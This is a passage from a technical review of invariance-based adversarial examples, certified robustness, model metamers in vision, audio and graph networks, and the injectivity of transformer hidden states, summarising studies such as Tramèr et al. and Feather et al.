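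For example, suppose the true label depends only on whether the first of two coordinates is positive, and take the input (0.3, 0). Moving slightly more than 0.3 to the left changes the label, but moving up by 5 does not. A model that classifies this input correctly and is constant within a radius of 0.5 around it is wrong at (−0.1, 0). One that is constant only within a radius of 0.2 may be right there, but it can still misclassify (0.3, 5). Any radius large enough to cover the harmless change also covers the harmful one.

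Tramèr and colleagues showed the same thing with photographs by replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, an $\ell_2$ change of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. This mismatch is unavoidable for small objects, because covering one changes the picture as a whole only slightly.

They call a distance *aligned* with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify every new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if one sets the distance between two different inputs to 1 when they belong to the same class and to 2 otherwise. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

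A safe radius may still exist. To avoid forced errors, it only has to be smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for every input, which is a much weaker condition than exact alignment. But a single radius is then limited by the image in the dataset with the smallest $\varepsilon^*(x)$, and *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* reports that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

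The forced errors come from choosing to train for constant predictions within a fixed radius of each input. Not every classifier must trade one kind of error for the other, since a perfect classifier makes neither. A classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust, but the preimage of that class is the entire input space.

A single flaw can cause both kinds of error. In the earlier example of a classifier that separates two spheres but ignores some coordinates, an inner point can move to the outer sphere without changing the prediction. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance* describes the reverse failure in a similar classifier, where an outer point can shrink in the coordinates the classifier uses and grow in the ignored ones. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the prediction changes. Using all the coordinates would fix both errors.

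### Changing digits within the limit

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to sizeable changes. To turn one digit into another by changing few pixels, they used an automated procedure:

1. Take the training images of all other digits, and rotate, shift, shear and resize them.
2. Choose the result closest to the original image, and mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the full range.
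3. Group the marked pixels into clusters, and try changing every combination of clusters.
4. Score the candidates with an image generator trained on digits, to find one that looks like the new digit without unnecessary changes.

The successful images differed from the originals in 25.9 of 784 pixels on average. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the researchers blended each digit towards a similar one, such as a 1 towards a 7 or a 4, as far as the limit allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

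Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label. The automated method succeeded for 55% of the images in the $\ell_0$ norm, and for 21% and 37% in the $\ell_\infty$ norm with limits of 0.3 and 0.4. Alterations made by hand succeeded for 26% and 88% at the same $\ell_\infty$ limits. The $\ell_0$ counts sum to 107 for 100 images, since the study also reports 34 images with the original label and 18 without a consensus. An earlier version gave 48 successes at the 70% threshold, which would make the total 100.

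The next table shows how often several models agreed with people's new labels on the successful images from the automated method. Binary-ABS is a defence that first reduces each pixel to black or white.

| Change | Undefended | Binary-ABS | Adversarially trained, $\ell_\infty$ | Adversarially trained, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 80% | 47% | 56% | 27% |
| $\ell_\infty$, up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
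| $\ell_\infty$, up to 0.4 | 51% | 8% | 16% | 19% |

Two other defences also did worse than the undefended network on all three sets. In five of the six entries for the adversarially trained networks, the changes went beyond those the networks were trained to resist, so these results do not contradict the protection that training was meant to provide. This reasoning does not apply to Binary-ABS, which had a measured accuracy of 60% under ordinary attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4.

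The percentages are based on few images. At a limit of 0.3, 21 changes succeeded, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. The comparison also depends on which undefended network is the baseline. In the earlier version of the study, the baseline agreed with people on 54% of the $\ell_0$ images and on none of the $\ell_\infty$ images, which was no better than some of the defences.

A better-controlled comparison used a series of networks trained by the same method, with $\ell_\infty$ limits from 0 to 0.4. As the limit rose, the networks' labels matched people's less often. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. The excess invariance also extended beyond the training limit. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended network on changes of 0.3 or more, although protection against ordinary attacks hardly extends past the training limit.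 A cautious limit therefore avoids the forced error inside the ball but may still encourage similar errors outside it.

A network that rounds its inputs can be robust to small changes on MNIST and still confuse different digits. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes most changes smaller than 0.5. But *Exploiting Excessive Invariance* shows two images that look like a 1 and a 4 to people and become identical after rounding. Both images are in the same preimage of the rounding step, so they produce the same activations in every later layer.

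### A certified defence that people disagree with

Some defences come with a proof of robustness. *Towards stable and efficient training of verifiably robust neural networks* (2019) presented a network that provably classifies at least 87% of the MNIST test images correctly under any $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all of their altered images for that limit, including those that people still read as the original digit.

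| Images | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 automated alterations | original labels | 96% |
| 100 automated alterations | people's labels | 63% |
| 50 alterations by hand | people's labels | 12% |

The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. It would guarantee accuracy if the true label also stayed the same. People gave new labels to 37% of the automated alterations and 88% of those made by hand, so the predictions of a network that never changed them would match people's labels about 63% and 12% of the time, respectively. The certified network's results match these figures.

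The 12% shows that the certified ball contains many images that the network misclassifies. It does not estimate how often such a network fails in ordinary use, because someone altered these images specifically to change their labels.

### Overly robust features

These networks can ignore changes that matter and still do well on ordinary test images. The balls around the training images can contain digits of another class without causing any conflict during training, as long as none of those digits is in the dataset. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset made this way might not contain their altered images.

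But this explains only how a network can fit its training data. To do well on new images, it also needs features that predict the label even after large changes to the image, though they do not determine what people see. Tramèr and colleagues call these *overly robust* features. One example is the number of pixels brighter than one half. This number presumably has little to do with being an 8 in general, but in MNIST it helps to identify 8s and is robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.4.

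They study the idea in a simple task with a hidden class $z$, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The features are

- $x_1 = z/2$, whose sign is the true label;
- $x_2$, which equals $z$ with probability $\frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$ and $-z$ otherwise;
- $d$ further features, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean $z/\sqrt{d}$ and variance $k$.

In the wider world, $k$ is large. If $k = 100$, $x_2$ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. But collecting a tidy dataset removes unusual inputs, which in the model lowers $k$ to $1 + \alpha$ for a small $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.1$, $x_2$ matches the class about 95% of the time.

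A classifier that uses only $x_2$ now does very well, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer, because $x_2$ is always −1 or 1. But changing $x_1$ from 0.5 to −0.1 flips the true label, and the classifier's answer stays the same. If the dataset also contains a little label noise, the classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy has the opposite weakness, because changes of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ to the features can flip its prediction. Training for robustness at a radius near 1 therefore replaces one kind of error with the other.

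An overly robust feature, like the planted shortcuts in shiftMNIST, predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The difference is that adversarial training can favour an overly robust feature over the one that defines the class, because small changes to the input cannot affect it.

If designers know which features are irrelevant, they can randomise them during training. In the simple task, randomising everything except $x_1$ leaves only the right feature to learn from. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this on MNIST by slightly rotating and shifting the digits before adding the adversarial changes. High robustness became harder to achieve when the limit on those changes was large, as expected if the network can no longer ignore real changes of label. The networks also agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large limits still agreed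 with people less often than an undefended network did.

### Robust training and the representation

An experiment a year earlier had suggested that adversarial training reduces excess invariance. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on a restricted version of it, with and without adversarial training against small $\ell_2$ changes. They took two random photographs and adjusted the first by gradient descent until its activations in the penultimate layer were close to those of the second. The adjusted photograph came to look like the second in the robust networks, but still looked like the first in the ordinary networks, as in the feature adversaries described earlier.

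They then required the adjusted photograph to stay within a fixed distance of the first. The ordinary networks still allowed close matches. In the robust networks, they could not find a close match until they allowed a distance much larger than the changes used in training. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, used the same kind of search on VGG-16 and DenseNet-161. The adjusted images again resembled the starting image in ordinary networks but took on features of the target in robust ones.

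These results are consistent with the MNIST study, because inputs with the same predicted class can have different activations. Turning a 3 into a 5 might move a robust network's first two logits from (6, 1) to (4, 3) without changing the predicted class. The altered digit is then in the original's argmax preimage but not in its preimage at the logits or any earlier layer. Tramèr and colleagues also say that their argument implies nothing about the earlier layers.

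The two studies may partly measure the same property. In a robust network, a small change to the pixels moves the activations only slightly, so it cannot make the network classify a goose as a dog while people still see a goose. For the same reason, the network may respond too little when a small change actually turns a 3 into a 5.

Tramèr and colleagues describe the earlier result as one about logits, but Engstrom and colleagues matched activations in the layer before the logits. Collisions could be rare in that layer and still be common at the logits, because the final projection can merge different activations. Robust training also doesn't remove the large preimages implied by the dimension count. The experiments show only that gradient descent from another photograph no longer finds a close match that still looks like that photograph.

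### Evidence from larger image datasets

There is now good evidence that changes within the standard size limits can alter the label people give a photograph. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used robust networks to find small $\ell_2$ changes that strongly altered which category people saw. Changes found with ordinary networks did not have this effect.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and co-authors found the problem in a widely used CIFAR-10 test that allows $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). Their best network classified 73.71% of the attacked images correctly. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 images the network got wrong. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of those 727, most of the human labelers gave the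 same wrong label as the network.

On those images, about 280 in all, the network changed its prediction and most people agreed with the new one, yet the test counted the change as an error. They are therefore not examples of excess invariance. A network could score 100% only by keeping the original labels, which would make the same images invariance-based examples. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 79.49%. The human study was small, and some of the images were hard to recognise even before the attack, so the exact number of changed labels is uncertain.

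A possible remedy is to keep the changes used in training from damaging the parts of an image that matter for its label. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) takes this approach. But the 330 people in its survey were asked whether an image had been altered, not what it showed, so their answers don't establish whether the altered images still matched their labels.

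It is less clear whether robust networks are also more invariant on photographs. Balasubramanian and colleagues examined triangles whose corners were a source image and two images found by level set traversal. They measured how much of each triangle stayed within 0.1 of the network's confidence on the source image. Adversarial training raised this share from 51% to 79% for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 67% to 43% for the vision transformer DeiT-S. These triangles extend far beyond the small changes used in training, and many points inside them are blends of several photographs with no obvious true label.

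Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that robust networks assign high confidence to a less varied set of inputs. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They then measured how evenly the resulting images varied in different directions. If $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal directions, their effective dimension is

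$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This measure equals 1 if all the variation lies in one direction, and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in every direction. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, it was about 3,060 in an ordinary network and about 250 in the most robust ones. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones generally had lower values, and ImageNet models showed a similar trend. In the most robust networks, some of the images looked like horses, dogs or deer.

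Part of this decrease may come from the fixed confidence threshold of 0.9. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of only 60–70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%, so the threshold is stricter for robust networks. The search also starts from noise that varies in every direction, and images that need little adjustment keep most of that variation. The measure therefore depends on how far the search has to move as well as on the shape of the set. Strictly, the set always has full dimension, because a small enough change to any of its members keeps the confidence above 0.9.

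Even with this reduction, the remaining sets contain a great many images that people would not put in the class. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searched for changes of at least a given size that left a network's correct prediction intact. On CIFAR-10, the images turned into coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label with a confidence of about 1. A separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images. Adversarial training did not lower the attack's success rate. A pilot with five people supported the gap between human and network recognition. However, most of these images are not invariance-based examples in the bounded sense, because the changes are large and people see no other class in them.

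## What matching activations reveal about a model's representation

Researchers often study a network by looking at the activations of a single layer. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from those activations, such as whether a photograph shows an animal. Other methods convert the activations into a list of features or a description in words. Each of these methods computes some function $g$ of the activations. If $x$ and $x'$ lie in the same layer preimage, then

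$$g(F_l(x')) = g(F_l(x)),$$

so the method gives the same answer for both. In the MNIST network described earlier, for example, no probe on the first layer could distinguish the 3 from the 6 that shared its activations, however much data its designers used.

A layer's preimages set the finest distinctions that any method that reads only that layer's activations can make, because some function can separate any two inputs whose activations differ. Actual methods usually make coarser distinctions. A linear probe gives the same output for activations that differ only in directions at right angles to its weights. A probe that reads only ResNet-50's 2,048 channel averages can't distinguish images that share those averages, even if their 7 × 7 grids before the averaging differ.

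Explanations that also use the input can avoid this limit, but not always in a helpful way. Some show how strongly each pixel affects a logit. The gradient of any logit is the same for the 3 and its altered version, because the same units are active in every layer. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives two different maps, but the difference comes entirely from the pixels, not from anything the network computed.

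The limit is also weaker when activations match only approximately. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the outputs for two inputs differ by at most $\|w\|$ times the distance between their activations. If that distance is 0.01, a probe with $\|w\| = 1{,}000$ could still produce outputs that differ by 10.

### Information that the model does not use

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the only logit is $h_1 + h_2$. A probe can recover $h_1 - h_2$ perfectly, although the output does not depend on it. In the invertible i-RevNet, a powerful enough probe could recover almost any information about the image from any layer before the final averaging. In the network that classified points on two spheres, the nuisance variables held information that the logits did not depend on.

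Comparing preimages at two depths gives some evidence about which information the model uses. If two inputs have different activations at layer $l$ but the same logits, the difference between them has no effect on the output. A probe on layer $l$ alone cannot establish this.

### Testing model metamers on people

The word "metamer" comes from the study of colour vision. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths look identical if they produce the same responses in the eye's three types of cone cell. No later stage of processing can tell the lights apart, as Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*. Scientists concluded from colour metamers that human vision reduces light to three numbers, more than a century before anyone found the physical basis.

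Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied networks for vision and hearing. Starting from noise, they used a gradient search to look for an input whose activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those of a natural image or sound. They used no image prior in the main experiments. If a network's invariances resemble those of people, people should recognise the resulting input as the same kind of thing as the original.

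The search ran for 24,000 steps per metamer. When matching a ReLU layer, the researchers set its derivative to 1 everywhere during the search, because noise leaves many units inactive and inactive units normally have zero gradient. In networks with skip connections, they matched activations only where all branches had rejoined, so that later layers would match too.

A metamer had to pass two checks before anyone saw it:

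1. Its activations had to match the original's far better than those of unrelated inputs. The researchers used three measures of similarity and compared each with the values for a million random pairs from the training data.
2. The network had to give the metamer the same label as the original.

The vision experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In the hearing experiments, participants listened to two seconds of speech and identified the word in the middle from a list of 793. Most experiments had 20 to 23 participants. In earlier laboratory pilots with natural inputs, people scored about 89% on the images and 86% on the words.

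Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a metamer, rather than whether they could tell it from the original, which is a stricter test. A network trained only to name objects may reasonably discard details that people can see, and that alone would make it fail the stricter test. But if people cannot recognise a metamer, they can also tell it from the original, so the network fails both tests.

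### Recognition falls with depth

Metamers for early layers looked much like the original images, and people recognised them easily. People recognised fewer of the metamers for later layers and were close to chance on those for the last layers, although the networks still recognised these images as well as the originals. This happened with all ten standard vision networks, including five trained on larger datasets. People's mistakes on the late-layer metamers had no consistent pattern, and many of the images looked like noise. Both hearing networks showed the same decline in human recognition.

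Training labels did not cause the metamers from late layers to be unrecognisable. Those metamers were also mostly unrecognisable in networks that learned without labels, by giving similar activations to different crops of the same image. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers more recognisable either.

Adversarial training made the metamers of vision networks significantly easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images in every network. In the hearing networks, recognition improved more when training applied the adversarial changes to the cochleagram, a map of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, rather than to the raw waveform.

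*Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (Harrington and Deza, 2022) applied the stricter test to peripheral vision, where people see less detail. Twelve participants tried to tell original photographs from images that matched their activations in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50. They could tell them apart almost perfectly at every distance from the centre of gaze when the network was trained normally. With an adversarially trained network, their accuracy fell towards chance further from the centre. Some of what the adversarially trained network discards may therefore be similar to what peripheral vision discards.

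However, more robust networks do not always have more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and metamer recognisability across 26 vision networks, but it came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two altered versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, also had similar robustness but very different metamers. One blurred its activations slightly before each subsampling step, because subsampling can otherwise turn fine patterns into false coarse ones. The other began with fixed filters modelled on the brain's first visual area, and added noise during training. The version with blurring had much more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers, but those from its last layers hardly improved.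 Subsampling can therefore explain part of the mismatch in this network's middle layers, but not in its last layers.

### Invariances peculiar to one model

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to all the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but did better on metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 combinations of network and layer, other networks largely recognised the same metamers that people did.

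This suggests that many of a network's invariances are specific to that network and not required by the task. If recognising a truck required ignoring certain differences, other good classifiers should ignore them too. Adversarial training probably removed some of these invariances, because if it had only replaced them with other peculiar ones, other networks would still have failed to recognise the metamers.

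People might also have peculiar invariances, but nobody can check directly because the search needs gradients from the brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced these invariances in networks, so a recognition system can do without at least some of them. They also suggest that the brain may not merge inputs as these networks do. For example, it could represent a word and the speaker's voice in separate directions, then read off the word without discarding the voice. In that case, a network layer with a large preimage would differ from the brain even if every input in the preimage had the right label.

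### Matching several networks at once

If each network has its own invariances, an image that matches a reference in several networks should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search switched between networks every ten steps to look for an image close to the preimages of all of them. They used groups of three or four convolutional networks or vision transformers, with and without adversarial training, and matched activations at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

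About 25 other networks then classified the resulting images. Lukas and colleagues report average accuracies of 48%, 55% and 42% for the three depths, whereas accuracy on late metamers had usually been below 20% in earlier experiments. Groups of convolutional networks did well even without adversarial training. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified, so an image can look natural without preserving the relevant content.

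The images that match in all four networks are a subset of each network's own preimage, which still contains unrecognisable images, so the improvement does not make any one network's invariances more like those of people. The study had no human participants, and its claims about what people can recognise are based on example images and automatic measures of image quality.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, used joint matching to compare families of networks. They studied encoding models, which predict a person's brain activity from a network's activations. They had 1,280 models, one for each combination of 80 networks (from 15 families), eight people and two visual areas. For each of 600 combinations of person, area and target image, they made one metamer per family, or 9,000 in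 total. Each metamer had to preserve the responses that all the models in its family predicted for the target image.

The researchers then measured how well the metamers preserved the predictions that models from other families made for the original image. An error of 0 means identical predictions, and an error of 1 is the average for two unrelated photographs. The mean error was 0.087 within a family and 0.413 between families. Much of what one family ignores therefore affects another's predictions, although the metamers preserved far more than an unrelated photograph would.

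The errors also depended on which family was used to make the metamers and which was tested on them. In one set of results, metamers made with the VGG family preserved other families' predictions fairly well, but other families' metamers did not preserve VGG's. The MobileNet family had the opposite pattern. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that unequal constraints may partly explain such differences. The VGG family had eight networks and MobileNet had three. Each model first reduced its network's activations to 256 numbers, so matching all of VGG could impose up to 2,048 conditions on the image, compared with 768 for MobileNet. Their results also describe the complete path from image to predicted brain response, so they do not isolate the invariances of the network itself.

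### Metamers of graph networks

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), extends the method to networks that process graphs, such as sets of articles linked by citations. Each node, such as an article, has a list of features, such as the words it contains. The network combines these with the features of the node's neighbours to predict a label. The researchers tested six architectures on five datasets. They kept the links fixed and searched for new features that produced the same first-layer activations as the originals.

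| Architecture and dataset | Similarity of new features to original | Predicted labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 11% | 96% |
| GIN, Squirrel | 2% | 91% |
| GAT, PubMed | 42% | 99.9% |
| Graphormer, PubMed | 43% | 99.8% |

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the two sets of features. When the researchers changed the links instead, the search found only graphs almost identical to the original, and even these changed about 20% of the labels. Xu and colleagues conclude that metamers based on links do not exist for the two architectures they tested. The failed search suggests that such metamers are harder to find, but it cannot prove that none exist.

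Large preimages are unsurprising in these networks because the layers are narrow. Xu and colleagues tested layers with 16, 32 and 64 units per node, while PubMed, the dataset with the fewest features per node, has 500. Even with 64 units, the input can change along at least 436 directions per node without changing the layer's activations. Wider layers gave metamers closer to the original, as this count would predict. Replacing ReLU with a function that does not send negative values to zero had the same effect.

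The paper describes its results as a gap between graph networks and human intuition, but the study did not include human judgments of the graphs. A low cosine similarity does not show that two articles should have different labels, since articles on the same subject can share few words. The test of other models also differs from the one by Feather and colleagues, because each network was retrained on another network's metamers before classifying the original data. The lowest accuracy after retraining was 71%, about five points below the results for original features, though the paper calls some of the drops dramatic. The metamers therefore contained most of what a new network needed to learn the labels.

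### Starting from human perception

These studies all begin with a model's metamers, but *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) used people's answers to guide the search. It changed a photograph step by step along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. After each change, participants saw the original and the altered image, then one of them again, and decided which it was. Correct answers made the next change smaller and mistakes made it larger, until participants were right about 71% of the time. Eight people each completed 54 conditions, which combined three layers, three directions per layer, increases and decreases along each direction, and three distances from the centre of gaze.

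The researchers measured each change in units of its standard deviation across natural images. At the closest distance, the average threshold was 50.7 for the first layer, 0.51 for an intermediate one and 0.17 for the last one before the classifier. These units are hard to compare between layers, so the researchers also measured how much the images themselves changed. First-layer changes again had to be the largest before people noticed them.

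Kamao and colleagues conclude that the early layer matches human vision less well than the later ones. This is compatible with the earlier finding that late layers diverge from human vision, because the two experiments measure opposite errors and a network can make both. Feather and colleagues found images that look different to people but produce almost the same activations in a late layer. The first-layer changes in *MAME* produce images that people can't tell apart, although the layer's activations differ considerably. The *MAME* experiment also explored only a few directions, based on overall statistics of the activations that ignore where things are in the image.

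### How close the matches are

Like the results of the earlier gradient searches, these metamers are only approximate collisions. They show that the difference between the two inputs changes the activations little compared with typical differences between images, but the layer may still retain information about that difference.

For that weaker claim, the checks by Feather and colleagues are good evidence. The metamers' activations usually correlated with the originals' at close to 1, and small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise, so poor matching is unlikely to explain the low scores. The label check adds less, because many different logits lead to the same label. Claims about exact invariance need other methods, such as the linear programs for a single layer or the logit metamers from invertible networks.

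### Unnatural samples

Another objection is that a search from noise finds strange members of a preimage that the network would never encounter in use. Ono and colleagues concede that their metamers may reveal how the models behave on unfamiliar inputs, and that nobody has tested whether their findings hold for more natural ones. Feather and colleagues say that their search does not sample the preimage evenly. This could distort comparisons between networks if the search finds peculiar invariances more easily in some than in others.

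One strange input in a preimage is enough to refute the claim that a network ignores only what people ignore, but claims about how large or typical the mismatch is depend on how the preimage was sampled. Adversarially trained networks are a useful control because they can have the same architecture as ordinary ones, and therefore the same minimum number of free directions. Searches on them start from the same kind of noise but produce more recognisable images, so neither the noise nor the size of the layers can fully explain the difference.

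Broderick and colleagues tested the effect of the starting image directly, using simple models that average brightness or contrast over windows that widen towards the edge of vision. They measured the critical window size, which is the largest size, relative to distance from the centre of gaze, at which people could not tell two images apart. In the contrast model, when people compared a metamer with the original, the critical size was similar whether the search started from noise (0.065) or from another photograph (0.068). When they compared two metamers, it was 0.252 with noise and 0.114 with photographs, so metamers made from photographs were easier to tell apart.

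Starting from noise thus produced metamers that looked like one another, but it did not change how easily people could distinguish them from the original. This supports using noise in recognition tests, which are closer to a comparison with the original than to a comparison between metamers. The support is limited because only one participant, one of the researchers, completed the comparisons with photographs as starting images, and because the models were much simpler than a deep network.

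### What an image prior adds

With an image prior, a metamer's appearance depends on the prior as well as the network. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, used this to explain why earlier studies had disagreed about whether late layers resemble human vision. They ran the same search with no prior, with a prior that favours natural-looking images, and with a penalty for looking like the target. In the first case, people judged whether each result looked more like the target or the starting noise. The table gives the percentage who chose the target.

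| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.0 | 93.2 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 5.3 | 99.5 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 96.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 38.8 |

These scores for adversarially trained networks are higher than one might expect from the results of Feather and colleagues, partly because an image can look more like a photograph than like noise and still be hard to name. Adversarial training also does not always have the same effect, since VGG16 scored low on CIFAR-10.

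With the natural-looking prior, even the ordinary networks' images contained some of the target's colours and patterns. Feather and colleagues found that adding a smoothness penalty, one such prior, made an ordinary AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. At the penalty's strongest setting, the activations matched so poorly that only 2 of 400 metamers for one early layer passed their checks. The lack of a smoothness penalty therefore cannot explain the whole gap between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

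Stronger priors are appropriate for studying people. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (Zelinsky, 2026) used an image generator to combine detailed features from the places where a viewer had looked with blurred features from the rest of the scene. Viewers judged some of the generated scenes to be the same as the originals, although they differed. The generator supplies realistic content wherever the features don't determine it, so its pictures could hide the kind of invariance that Feather and colleagues were looking for.

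The penalty for resembling the target had the opposite effect, bringing the measured agreement with human perception close to zero for every network, including the adversarially trained ones. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend searching without a prior when comparing networks, since each of the other two versions pushes all the networks towards similar scores. But a search without a prior finds only some of the matching images. With an adversarially trained network, it can turn noise into a recognisable dog and miss an image that looks nothing like a dog but has nearly the same activations.

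## Language models: why different prompts rarely share a hidden state

A language model accepts only sequences of tokens from a fixed list, whereas an image classifier accepts any point in a continuous space of pixel values. A language model's possible prompts therefore form a finite set. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ prompts of ten tokens. These prompts are isolated points, so a map can merge infinitely many vectors and still keep all the prompts apart.

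For example, suppose the inputs are pairs of digits from 0 to 9, and a layer multiplies them by the one-row matrix (10 1). The direction (1, −10) is in its nullspace, so the layer merges whole lines of the plane. Yet for pairs of digits, the output is simply the two-digit number they spell, and no two pairs share it. The row (1 1) does merge some pairs, such as (1, 2) and (2, 1), but failures like this require special weights. A row $(w_1, w_2)$ gives two pairs the same output only if

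$$w_1 \Delta_1 + w_2 \Delta_2 = 0,$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the differences between the pairs. This equation describes a line in the plane of possible weights. Finitely many lines have no area, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution separate all 100 pairs with probability 1.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a similar result for transformers.

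### The hidden state at the last position

A transformer language model converts each token of the prompt into a vector of $d$ numbers, called its embedding. In the design that Nikolaou and colleagues analyse, the model then adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. A stack of blocks updates these vectors. In each block, attention adds to each position's vector a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, and then a small feedforward network processes each position separately. Both steps have skip connections. A position's vector after a block is its hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position.

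Let $r(s; \theta)$ be this final state for the prompt $s$ and the weights $\theta$. The theorem assumes that the initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Then, with probability 1, no two different prompts up to the model's maximum length have the same final state, either at the start or after any fixed number of training steps.

An earlier layer's hidden states, taken together, must also differ between prompts, because they determine the final state. But before the first block, the last position's state contains only the last token and its position, so many prompts share it. Attention can bring in the missing information later, because the other positions still hold it. The rule that a lost distinction stays lost therefore applies to all of a layer's positions together, not to a single position.

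### Why collisions have measure zero

The proof for the initial weights has three steps:

1. Fix two different prompts $s$ and $t$, and consider the squared distance $h(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(t;\theta)\|^2$ as a function of the weights. This function is *real-analytic*, which means that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Matrix products, exponentials and reciprocal square roots of positive numbers all have this property, as do the smooth activation functions of current language models, and combining such functions preserves it.
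2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. One choice of weights that separates $s$ from $t$ is therefore enough to show that almost all choices do.
3. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

For the second step, Nikolaou and colleagues construct the weights by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token or length, they set all the blocks to zero, so that the embeddings pass through unchanged, and choose embeddings or position vectors that differ. If the prompts differ only at an earlier position, they set one attention head so that the last position takes nearly all its information from that earlier position.

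Gradient descent could spoil this only by compressing a set of weights with positive volume into the set where collisions occur. One training step maps $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. The determinant of this map's derivative measures how the step changes small volumes. It is also real-analytic, so again one example is enough to show that it is almost never zero. Nikolaou and colleagues take all the weights to be zero. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss then has the eigenvalues $\|w\|$ and $-\|w\|$, each $d$ times, and otherwise only zeros. Here $w$ is the difference between equal probabilities for all tokens and the target probabilities. The determinant is therefore

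$$(1 - \eta^2 \|w\|^2)^d,$$

which is positive for step sizes below 1, because $\|w\|$ is always less than 1.

### Two inputs that switch off every unit

The argument fails for ReLU, which is not analytic at zero. Consider one ReLU unit with weight $w$ and bias $b$, and the two inputs 1 and 2. The unit outputs zero for both whenever

$$w + b \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad 2w + b \le 0.$$

These inequalities describe a wedge in the plane of possible weights and biases. If $w$ and $b$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, they fall in the wedge about 45% of the time. A layer with ten such units sends both inputs to the zero vector about 1 time in 3,000. The difference between the two outputs is therefore zero on a set of weights and biases with positive volume, but not everywhere.

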